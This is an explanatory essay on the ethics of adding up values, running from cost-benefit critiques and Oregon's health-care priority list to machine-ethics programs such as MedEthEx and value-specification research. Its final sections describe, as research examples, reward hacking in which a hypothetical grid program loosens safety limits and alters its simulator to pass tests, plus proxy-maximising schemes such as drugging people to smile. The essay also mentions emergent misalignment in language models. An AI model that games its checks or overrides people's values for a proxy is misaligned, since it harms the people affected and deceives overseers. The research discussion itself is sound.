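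Tribe also objected that analysts take people's wants as given. He developed this point in "Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees", in *When Values Conflict* (1976), a collection on environmental policy. Officials in Los Angeles had lined a road with plastic trees. If the only test is whether people get what they want, the objection to plastic trees disappears once people get used to them. Tribe thought that public choices also shape what people want, so analysts cannot treat wants as a fixed measure of success.

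The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a related case in "Utilitarianism and Cost-Benefit Analysis" (1977), written for a volume on the American electric power industry. He argued that business managers who had never read Bentham practised his theory every day. Before they could add up costs and benefits, however, they had to settle questions that no calculation can answer: which alternatives to compare, since the list of possible actions has no natural end; which effects to count as costs or benefits; whose view of those effects to accept; and how far into the future to follow them. The highway program in the earlier example compared three routes, and nobody had included a railway line or a lower speed limit among the options.

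Like Tribe's, MacIntyre's argument did not depend on computers. It concerned managers and drew on research with them, which *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation* (Beadle and Moore, 2006) places within his wider work on organisations. He later recalled that power company executives tended to answer much the same question differently depending on whether they spoke as executives, parents or citizens. Their job kept them from using some of their values, so the single-mindedness that Neisser found in programs also occurs in people at work.

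Analysts could respond to Tribe by scoring consultation and adding the score to the total. In *Morality* (1972), Williams had already described the dilemma this creates. If the defender of a hard-to-measure value refuses to put a number on it, the value drops out of the sum. If he supplies a number, it misrepresents what he cares about and is usually too small to change the result. The highway example is a partial exception, since pricing each household's loss did save the old town.

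### The weighted sum and its conditions

The best technical answer to this dilemma came from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people make hard choices by drawing out their own preferences and beliefs. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when someone may legitimately combine several goods in one score. The simplest combination is the additive formula:

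u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Each u on the right scores one attribute, such as cost or safety, from 0 for the worst result under consideration to 1 for the best. Each k is that attribute's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Samuel's checkers score was also a weighted sum.

Keeney and Raiffa derived the weights on cost and safety from a decision maker's choices, without assuming that the two are made of the same thing. To find the weight on safety, the analyst asks the decision maker to compare a certain result that is best on safety and worst on everything else with a gamble that gives the best result on everything with probability p and the worst on everything otherwise. The analyst varies p until the person has no preference between the two, and that value of p is the weight. Because the method requires only a series of choices, researchers have since been able to fit utility functions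 to the answers of language models.

The additive formula is valid only under additive independence, which means that the person cares about the chances of each result on each attribute separately, and not about which results occur together. This condition often fails. Suppose a village has two wells, and either can supply nearly all the water it needs. Under plan A, there is an even chance that both wells work and an even chance that neither does. Under plan B, exactly one well will work, and it is equally likely to be the north or the south one. Each well has a 50 per cent chance of working under either plan, so an additive formula must score the plans equally. But the villagers will strongly prefer plan B, which never leaves them without water.

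For such cases Keeney and Raiffa gave a weaker condition, under which the person's preferences among gambles on one attribute do not depend on the fixed level of the other. If this holds both ways, the formula for two attributes gains one more term:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

If the villagers rate one working well at 0.9 and two at 1, each weight is 0.9 and the last coefficient is −0.8. Plan A then scores 0.5 and plan B scores 0.9. With more attributes, a similar multiplicative formula needs one extra constant. If the weaker condition also fails, the analyst can redefine the attributes, for instance by replacing the two wells with "litres of water per household", or ask the person directly about combinations. Samuel's later scoring table similarly rated combinations of features.

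This answers the simple complaint that nobody can add apples and oranges. Anyone who chooses consistently among baskets of fruit already has rates of exchange, even if they can't state them. Hampshire's prohibitions are harder to accommodate, because a person who will not torture for any benefit has no value of p to report. The analyst can remove the forbidden options first and score the rest, much as Simon's satisficing program rejects any plan that breaks a limit, but then the prohibition is not part of the formula. Sen and Williams, in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, also thought it begged a large question to assume that rational people need one criterion for every decision. Keeney and Raiffa's weights reflect the preferences of whoever answers the questions, so MacIntyre's question about whose view to accept remains open.

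### Oregon adds up its treatments

Oregon had to answer that question for a whole population. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to Baker's lecture notes, *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* (1999), the state then refused a bone marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, and the public outcry pushed legislators to look for a method they could defend. They planned to cover 210,000 people instead of 130,000 but pay for fewer services. A Health Services Commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four consumers would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

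The commission's first ranking, in 1990, scored about 1,600 pairs of a condition and its treatment by this ratio:

cost ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Doctors and other providers gave the probabilities of death, full recovery and various lasting symptoms, with and without the treatment. The values came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, who rated symptoms and disabilities on a scale from 0 for death to 100 for perfect health. To estimate the gain, the staff multiplied each outcome's probability by its value, added up the products, and subtracted the total without treatment from the total with it. The ratio was therefore the dollars spent for each additional year of healthy life, and treatments with lower ratios ranked higher.

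David Hadorn, a doctor who had advised the commission, published some of the figures in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991. The last column here gives the ratio calculated from his rounded figures.

| Treatment | Cost | Gain (0 to 1) | Years | Dollars per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 118 |
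| Splints for a painful jaw joint | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | 123 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 123 |

An ectopic pregnancy develops outside the womb and can kill the woman by internal bleeding. Surgery to save her ranked beside tooth capping because it costs as much as about 105 caps, and 105 small gains lasting four years add up to nearly as many healthy years as one life saved. The arithmetic was correct, but the result depends on treating 105 people's better teeth as equal to one woman's life.

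The ranking never reached the legislature. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that it conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. They describe a pattern in which cheap, effective treatments for minor complaints, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, came above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. They concluded that the ratio measures what it costs to remedy a condition and cannot show how important it is to treat it.

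### The rule of rescue or bad data

Hadorn argued that the method was at fault, and that no improvement in the data would have made the public accept the list. Ranking by cost per healthy year ignores what ethicists call the rule of rescue, the duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, whatever it costs.

David Eddy, a doctor and health policy analyst, defended the method later that year in the same journal. According to Baker, Eddy blamed much of the trouble on categories that were too broad and on errors in estimating outcomes and their duration. He also thought that critics had overlooked cost by comparing one operation with one cap, when the same money would pay for 105 caps. He pointed out that a method would be useless if it only confirmed what people already believed.

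The ratio is sensitive to errors. If a cap had cost $381 instead of $38.10, its figure would have been 1,190 and it would have ranked far lower. Random errors should have placed some grave conditions too high and others too low, but DiPrete and Coffman report a consistent tilt towards minor conditions. Such a tilt would come from the method, as Hadorn thought, or from a bias that affects all minor complaints.

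*The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) describes such a bias. In an earlier study, people rated life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand, which aches about once a month, at 92 out of 100. This rating makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death, which hardly anyone would believe on reflection. If Oregonians exaggerated the benefit of tooth capping in the same way, so that the true gain was 0.008 rather than 0.08, the ratio again rises to about 1,190.

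Baron and Ubel also tested whether people object to such lists because they attend to benefit and neglect cost. They asked 70 volunteers on the web to rate 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showed each a ranking based on their own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change it, and they tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up. Both correlations were small, about 0.1, so neglect of cost explains only part of the reaction. The result also doesn't show whether the ratings or the objections were mistaken. Someone who thinks a list ranks a life-saving operation too low may be forgetting the cost, or may be noticing something the rating scale left out.

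In another example from Baron and Ubel, a person rates a condition as halfway between death and health for a typical patient, yet prefers saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it. The first answer implies that curing 100 people is worth as much as saving 50 lives, and the second that it is worth less than saving 25. These answers contradict each other only if a judgement about one life is also a judgement about how to trade lives between people. This is the second use of commensurability, and utilitarianism requires it. Eddy thought a survey could include direct questions about this and count the satisfaction that people take in the rescue of others. In effect he would have added an attribute, as Keeney and Raiffa might advise. Hadorn's followers can answer that the duty to rescue limits the adding and is not one more thing to add. The commissioners' revolt doesn't settle this disagreement,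 because they would have rejected the list in either case.

### How Oregon changed the list

The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) replaced the ratio with a three-step procedure. First, the commissioners ranked 17 broad categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person needing the service, and whether it was essential to basic care, and gave each criterion a weight. Staff averaged the weighted scores. Preventing death with full recovery ranked first, maternity care second, infertility services fifteenth, and treatment that brings little or no improvement last. A computer algorithm then sorted many of the conditions into categories by how deadly they were and how much treatment helped, and the commissioners reviewed and changed its choices.

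In the second step, the commission ranked treatments within each category by net benefit, leaving out cost. In the third, commissioners moved items by hand wherever the result seemed unreasonable, this time considering cost. Appendix surgery went into the first category and fillings for decayed teeth into the tenth. Such categories let an official put one good before another without stating how much of one is worth how much of the other, although the commissioners had used a weighted sum to order the categories.

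The change also helped services that the formula could not properly score. Education and prevention do not treat a diagnosis, so providers had no comparable outcomes to report. Comfort care for the dying would have shown no gain, because providers estimated outcomes five years after the onset of a condition, and a patient in the last weeks of life would be dead by then with or without the care. The commission ranked comfort care seventh and classed it as essential, avoiding the trap Williams described by taking the value of such care out of the calculation.

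In 1992 federal officials raised a different objection, which made MacIntyre's question about whose values to accept a legal one. They rejected the plan on the ground that its quality-of-life survey conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, because respondents might have rated disabled lives low out of prejudice. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the commission had to remove the survey results and rely on whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, which left more to the commissioners' own judgement. Robert Kaplan, who had designed the original scale, was angry because without it a treatment that improves a disabled person's life but neither saves nor fully cures him counts for less. Both sides wanted to protect disabled people but disagreed about whether asking the public to rate disability protects or harms them.

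The federal government approved a revised plan in 1993. In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, with nine categories weighted from 1 to 100. A treatment's score is the product of four numbers: its category weight, the sum of its impact ratings (for effects on healthy years, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups), its effectiveness, and the share of patients who need care. Cost only breaks ties. In an invented example, a drug for a chronic disease (weight 75) that all patients need, with impact ratings adding up to 11 and an effectiveness of 4 out of 5, scores 3,300. A cream that quickly clears a rash (weight 5) and that half the patients need, with impact ratings adding up to 4 and an effectiveness of 5, scores 50. The cream would rank below the drug however little it cost, whereas a low price had raised the ranking of tooth caps earlier.

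The State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* reports that commissioners adjusted fewer than 5 per cent of the lines by hand under this formula, compared with over 70 per cent of cases under the previous one. The new formula may capture what people value. The commissioners may also, after 15 years of moving items by hand, have chosen weights that would reproduce their own earlier judgements. Oregon still uses the list, but Sandoe (2026), in *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)*, told legislators in February that federal permission to use it in its present form will end by January 1, 2027.

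## Machine ethics: programming more than one moral principle

The Oregon commissioners kept moving treatments by hand until the list matched their judgement. The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson hoped that a machine could learn from corrections like these. In the mid-2000s they wrote three programs that choose between actions on moral grounds. Researchers in their field, machine ethics, try to build moral principles into a machine's own decision procedure.

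Researchers in machine ethics accepted much of the early critics' argument. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, rejected every theory that relies on one absolute principle, because people's obligations can conflict. They thought the machine needed a better theory and a way to resolve conflicts between duties, and did not conclude that computers should be kept out of moral questions.

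### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, who had asked in 1979 how well machines decide, sorted machines in 2006 by how much of the ethics is in the machine. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose work helps or harms people. His example was the robot jockeys that had begun to replace young boys, some of them enslaved, in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount, behaves well because its designers built in safe behaviour. An explicit ethical agent contains moral principles and uses them to work out what to do. A full ethical agent can also do this, and it has consciousness, intentions and free will, as an ordinary adult does.

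The highway program that ignored people's homes was only an ethical impact agent. A fixed limit on the number of homes destroyed would make it an implicit ethical agent, but only for the harm its designers had thought of. In *Machine Ethics*, a collection they edited in 2011, Anderson and Anderson describe a robot whose designers missed a possible harm. The robot reminds a woman that her favourite television show is starting, but she has company and sends it away. It answers "You don't love me anymore" and slinks off, which delights her guests. The Andersons objected that this encourages her to expect a loving relationship the machine cannot have, much as ELIZA's users had confided in a program that matched keywords.

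The Andersons aimed to build explicit agents, which can justify a choice by citing a principle and can apply that principle to cases nobody foresaw. They argued that a machine would need free will and consciousness to be morally responsible for an act, but not to pick the right act and give a good reason for it.

### Jeremy and W.D. on a broken promise

The first program, Jeremy, applies Bentham's theory. For each action, the user names the people it affects and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable). The user also rates how likely the feeling is, and the program converts that rating to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and picks the action with the highest total.

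Suppose Ruth has promised to drive her elderly neighbour Sam to his brother's birthday party. That morning three friends ask her to go sailing, and they cannot take the boat out without her.

| Person | Keep the promise | Go sailing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 |
| Ruth | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Three friends | 0 | 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 4.8 |
| Net pleasure | 2.1 | 4.0 |

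Jeremy picks sailing. With only one friend, the total for sailing would fall to 0.8 and Jeremy would pick the party. The promise doesn't affect either result, because Sam's row would be the same if he had only been hoping for a lift.

The second program, W.D., is named after W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties and should fulfil each one unless a weightier one overrides it. He listed seven: to keep promises (fidelity), make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people justly, do good (beneficence), avoid causing harm (nonmaleficence) and improve oneself. The user rates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, again from 2 to −2. The program multiplies each rating by the duty's weight and adds up the results.

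| Duty | Keep the promise | Go sailing |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 2 | −2 |
| Beneficence | 1 | 2 |
| Nonmaleficence | 0 | −1 |
| The other four | 0 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | 3 | −1 |

The program W.D. picks the party, and would pick sailing only if beneficence weighed more than five times as much as each of the other duties. If the user thinks an answer is wrong, W.D. adjusts the weights, much as Samuel's checkers program did.

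W.D. therefore avoids Jeremy's mistake by counting more things, but it still adds them up, so enough beneficence can outweigh any promise. Ross would have accepted this in principle, since he thought duties could override one another. Hampshire would have objected because W.D. cannot rule out an act absolutely.

### MedEthEx learns from four refusals

The Andersons and Armen soon decided that fixed weights were too crude to capture how duties relate to one another. Their third program, MedEthEx, handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

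MedEthEx uses three duties from a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. The program learned from four cases. In each pair of numbers below, the first rates trying again and the second rates accepting the refusal.

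| Refusal | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | −1, 2 | Accept |
| A drug to ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of a false rumour | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, by a man convinced he has no cancer | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Try again |
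| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, 1 | Try again |

A weighted sum cannot give the right answer in every case in the table. Let h, g and a be the weights on avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The sum gives the right answer in the antibiotic case only if 3a is greater than 4h + 4g, so a must be more than a third larger than h + g. It gives the right answer in the chemotherapy case only if a is smaller than h + g. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

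This result depends on the scale, which the team chose. If a fully autonomous refusal scored 5 instead of 2, weights of 5, 5 and 8 would give the correct answer in all four cases. The example therefore shows only that a weighted sum fails on one natural scale.

MedEthEx instead uses inductive logic programming, which searches for conditions that every correct example meets and no incorrect example does. The incorrect examples were the same four cases with the verdicts reversed. The program compares two actions by subtracting one's ratings from the other's. It learned four tests, and an action is preferable if it passes any of them. One test, for instance, requires an action to be at least 1 point better on avoiding harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy. Together, the tests mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause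 any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

This dilemma has 18 possible cases, because harm and benefit each have three possible levels and a refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The learned rule answers all of them. Under this rule, no amount of harm or lost benefit justifies challenging a fully autonomous refusal, so MedEthEx can represent something close to one of Hampshire's prohibitions, which W.D. could not do. But the team's own ethicist supplied the verdicts, drawing on a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, so the rule's success on the 14 cases outside its training shows agreement with the people who trained it.

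### How much of the judging the machine does

A person must supply every rating in the tables, and the ratings largely determine the answer. In the sailing example, the Andersons' later version of Bentham's formula would also multiply each feeling by how long it lasts. If someone guesses that Sam's disappointment will last three days and every other feeling one day, the total for sailing drops from 4.0 to 0.8 and the party wins.

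The most important rating in MedEthEx is whether the refusal is fully autonomous. If it is, the program always recommends accepting the refusal. If it is not, the program recommends trying again in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit. Suppose the patient who refused the antibiotic found his faith only last month, after a bereavement. One doctor may see a sincere conviction and another a symptom of grief. The program will give them opposite advice, because it relies on the doctor to judge whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

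This fits the pattern Dreyfus described, because the health worker picks out what matters before the program starts. To help with this, Anderson and colleagues added an interface that leads the worker through a series of questions and converts the answers into ratings. This may help a beginner, but it relies on ethicists having thought of the right questions, and the worker still has to judge whether a patient is frightened or has firmly decided.

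The Andersons argued that gathering the facts is a separate problem, and that a person applying the same theory would need the same information. This is a good reply to the claim that machines must decide worse than people who have the same facts. But whether a patient is "not fully autonomous" is partly a moral judgement. Ross thought people settle conflicts between duties by judging the particular case. Anderson and colleagues objected that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, but a doctor who wants to override a patient can rationalise that too, by entering a lower rating for autonomy.

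Wiener's problem of the missing item also remains. MedEthEx leaves out Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, justice, so it cannot account for another patient who needs the same bed. The Andersons accepted that they might have to add duties when two morally different cases get the same ratings, but someone must notice the difference first.

Weizenbaum's complaint that nobody is responsible for a machine's verdict applies less to MedEthEx, because it only advises and, as with MYCIN, the doctor who decides can check its reasoning. The team started with an adviser partly because people would accept one more readily and because it could pass the hardest questions back to them.

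### Designing from the top down or the bottom up

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) distinguishes two ways to build such systems. A top-down designer starts with a moral theory and turns it into a procedure, as in Jeremy. A bottom-up designer gives the machine experience and feedback and lets it develop standards, as a child does. Top-down designs run into conflicting rules and consequences that nobody can fully calculate. Bottom-up designs can leave their makers unsure what the machine has learned. Wallach and Allen favoured combining the two approaches. MedEthEx does this on a small scale, taking its duties from a textbook and its way of balancing them from cases.

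In an interview in the Austrian defence ministry's collection *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (BMLV, 2010), Allen said they wanted to know how to improve the machines that people were already building. He thought philosophers exaggerate disagreement because they concentrate on hard cases, whereas utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train. Such agreement is enough to keep a robot from doing obvious harm, but it helps less with questions such as Oregon's, where the people who had to decide disagreed about what mattered. MedEthEx has the same limit, because it can learn a rule only where experts agree on the cases.

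Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, proposed a design that relies more on learning. They drew on Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom from experience of particular situations. They suggested that a machine could learn good conduct by imitating people of good character, observing how others react, and reviewing its own past actions. They rejected adding a separate ethics module to a finished system, since for Aristotle virtue belongs to the whole agent. This comes closer than MedEthEx to answering Dreyfus, because nobody has to list the relevant considerations beforehand. But somebody has to choose whom the machine imitates, and much of the moral judgement lies in that choice.

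### Should a robot be a utilitarian?

Other researchers saw no need for a list of duties. The programme of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 2005 symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005) includes a paper on a household robot based on utilitarianism and another on deontological machine ethics, which starts from duties.

At the same meeting, the philosopher Christopher Grau spoke about the film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer seizes control of people, and has some of them killed, to protect humanity as a whole. A later version of the talk, *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2009), considers whether utilitarianism might suit a robot better than a person. Williams's objection about integrity does not apply to a robot with no self and no projects. But a second objection, that utilitarianism lets the good of the many override the rights of the few, concerns the people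 affected, so it is just as strong when a robot does the calculating. Grau therefore suggested that robots might follow one ethic with each other and another with people.

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) argued that a care robot should have a single duty, to bring about enough expected welfare rather than the most possible. The Andersons had praised Ross's theory for allowing needed exceptions to simpler rules. Lucas and Comstock replied that this assumes what the Andersons had to prove, because a utilitarian will not agree that those exceptions are needed. They also claimed that their single duty gives results at least as acceptable when a patient refuses treatment. Since both sides test their theories against intuitions about the same few cases, such results are unlikely to settle which theory is right.

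### From prototypes to language models

The Andersons later built GenEth, a program that helps ethicists work out principles for other kinds of dilemma. *GENETH* proposes that these principles should come from a consensus of ethicists that remains open to revision. The Andersons held that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and they used the program to locate the disagreement, such as in how much weight each side gives a duty.

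MedEthEx never got beyond an early prototype. About fifteen years later, a German-led team used the same four medical principles in a program called METHAD, which covers a wider range of cases. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes its fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes represent features of the case, such as the patient's age, and whose links represent how the nodes influence one another. The designers again chose the features, and the network learned from example cases how to combine them. By then machine ethics had produced many small systems, but researchers still disagreed about which moral theory suited which task and had no objective way to test whether a system worked.

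By 2025 the machines giving moral advice to large numbers of people were language models, which did not come out of this work. Their developers mostly use a bottom-up method, training the models on human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers. Some also add principles in ordinary language. In 2022, for example, Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles. Such a model is hard to place among Moor's four kinds. It can state a principle and apply it to a new case, as an explicit ethical agent should, but a reader cannot check that the principle produced the answer, whereas a doctor using MedEthEx can check this with its four tests.

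The Andersons insisted on principles that people can inspect, and a finding from early 2025 supports them. After researchers further trained language models on insecure computer code, the models endorsed violence and authoritarian rule in answers on unrelated subjects. The code examples mentioned neither, and the researchers could not clearly explain the change. Unlike MedEthEx, the models had no rule that the researchers could look up and correct.

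## Value specification: the objection restated for machines that reason well

While the Andersons were trying to give machines better moral principles, other researchers asked what a very capable machine would do with a slightly incomplete goal. They worked on value specification, the problem of stating an objective that captures what people want, or having a machine learn one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, set out much of the argument.

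All three dropped step 2 of the five-step objection, the claim that a machine cannot form new concepts or question its objective. They imagined a machine that forms concepts better than people do, and concluded that an incomplete objective does more damage in such a machine.

### Understanding a purpose without adopting it

Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine intelligent enough to work out what its makers meant could still pursue the goal they had actually built into it. Soares drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex led to offspring, but people who have learned this have not concluded that contraception is wrong. Soares concluded that designers must give a machine knowledge of human intentions and also build it to act on that knowledge.

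The analogy shows that an agent can understand a purpose without being motivated by it, but not that this will usually happen. Natural selection involved no attempt to teach anyone its "purpose", whereas a designer can train a machine to follow instructions and correct it when it does not.

Soares's argument also works only if there is reason to expect the goal to be incomplete. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) draws on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which runs from life and health to friendship, freedom and adventure. *Complexity of value*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, claims that nobody could encode Frankena's list in one page of computer code, but concedes that nobody can establish this for certain without first settling what makes something valuable.

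Soares separated two claims in Yudkowsky's view. The first is that human values are complex, meaning that no simple principle generates them all. The second is that they are fragile, meaning that getting a single one wrong, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly everything worth having. Neisser had already argued that people have many motives. The fragility claim is stronger, and Soares assumed it without defending it. If it is false, a machine that got most human values right might produce a future that people would find somewhat disappointing but good.

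### Why omitted variables go to extremes

Soares took an example from Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and gestures. A more intelligent system would then choose the actions that produced the most happiness, as the recogniser measured it. Soares pointed out that the most efficient way to score highly would be to manufacture vast numbers of tiny mechanical figures that imitate happy people. Hibbard later accepted that his proposal had this flaw.

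Hibbard's goal counted happy-looking, human-shaped things without specifying their size or whether they were conscious. Nobody would think to specify either, because nearly every such thing people encounter is a person. The omission matters only once a machine can make ones that are tiny or not conscious.

Russell described the general pattern in a 2014 comment that Soares quoted. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens because the variables usually draw on the same limited money, land, time or attention, so the machine can take resources from variables outside its objective and use them for those inside it.

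Soares argued that forbidding each bad result as someone thinks of it fails because the machine is still maximising the same thing. If a rule prohibits mechanical figures, the machine might drug people into smiling. If another rule prohibits drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly.

Even a crude search, far short of a superhuman intellect, can find a solution that nobody considered. Soares cited an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a simple program modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby machines. In a simulation containing only the features its designers thought relevant, it would have had to produce a real oscillator. A more powerful search will cover more of the possibilities that people overlook.

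### A town that forgets its river

A small invented example shows how a machine's score can differ from what people value. A town has ten units of water to divide between its farms (a) and its river (b), and the townspeople value a division at √a + √b. Each extra unit in either place is worth less than the one before, so they prefer some of both to all of one. A machine controls the sluices, and its objective function counts only the water that reaches the farms. At the start, the farms and the river have two units each, and the other six are in a reservoir.

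| Farms (a) | River (b) | Machine's score | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the machine gives the farms water from the reservoir, so its score and the value to the town rise together. Once the reservoir is empty, at (8, 2), each further unit has to come from the river, and the score keeps rising while the value falls. A weaker machine that could open only the reservoir sluice would have stopped when the value was at its peak.

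An inspector who visited early would have found the town better off whenever the score went up, and might reasonably have left the machine alone. But this town's loss is limited, because the river can lose only the water it has, and even at (10, 0) the townspeople are better off than at the start.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such losses are certain and how large they can become. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources mean they cannot all grow at once. A robot pursues a measurable proxy for what the person wants, and this proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

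Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its lowest possible level. If any water were left in the river, for example, the robot could raise its score by sending some to the farms, so it would not have finished. They noted that this result may be harmless, because the lowest possible level of an attribute may be tolerable.

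Their main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. However low a value someone names, complete optimisation of the proxy will leave the person below it, provided two things are true:

1. Among the states that are possible and at least as good as any given level, no attribute can run off to infinity. (Mathematicians call such a set compact.) Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
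2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The town's river does not meet the second condition because it cannot hold less than zero water. Suppose the pumps can also draw down the groundwater beneath it, so b can become negative. Suppose also that the townspeople value a division at −2^(−a) − 2^(−b), which means a severe shortage lowers the value sharply. The starting point (2, 2) is worth −0.5 and (8, 2) is worth −0.25. After that the value falls to −1 at (10, 0), −32 at (15, −5) and about −1,000 at (20, −10), and only the depth the pumps can reach limits how far it falls.

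The first condition fails if goods are perfect substitutes. If the townspeople cared only about the total, a + b, moving a unit from the river to the farms would leave them no worse off. The theorem therefore applies to people who cannot make up for the loss of one thing with endless amounts of another. Both value formulas put farms and river on a single scale, so the theorem does not require the goods to be incommensurable. A follower of Bentham could accept the whole proof, so this objection differs from Hampshire's and Williams's.

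Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then drops, and the same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

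### How skill can make things worse

The theorem assumes that the machine optimizes its proxy as far as possible. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to tell a machine to make such optimization safe. They considered objectives based only on outcomes, and contrasted them with those based directly on actions, as when designers train a system to imitate people.

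Marklund and colleagues compared two robots whose designers have told them nothing useful. One has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, harmless because it is incompetent. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary objective, which might lead it to change the world beyond recognition. The researchers defined a catastrophe as any result worse than a threshold between what these two robots would achieve.

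Their main result is a minimum amount of information, in bits, that the designer must supply to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

Here D measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. The number p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the most attainable outcome if it aimed for it, averaged over the environments it might face. The factor 1 ÷ p appears because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs to describe a long list of alternatives.

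Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective would achieve 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are far rarer or far harder to attain. Marklund and colleagues thought they would be. For a program that maintains a company's software, they suggested that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The practical importance of the result depends on these rough guesses.

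The basic theorem also assumes that learning that people value one outcome tells the machine nothing about how they value any other. In practice, anyone who learns that a blackout in March is bad can infer the same about one in April. Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argued that the requirement would probably remain enormous, but they left most forms of generalisation to later work.

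Marklund and colleagues illustrated how competence can do harm with a program that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the program loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An unskilled programmer could not have got such a change accepted. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. They acknowledged that most known cases of reward hacking had been benign.

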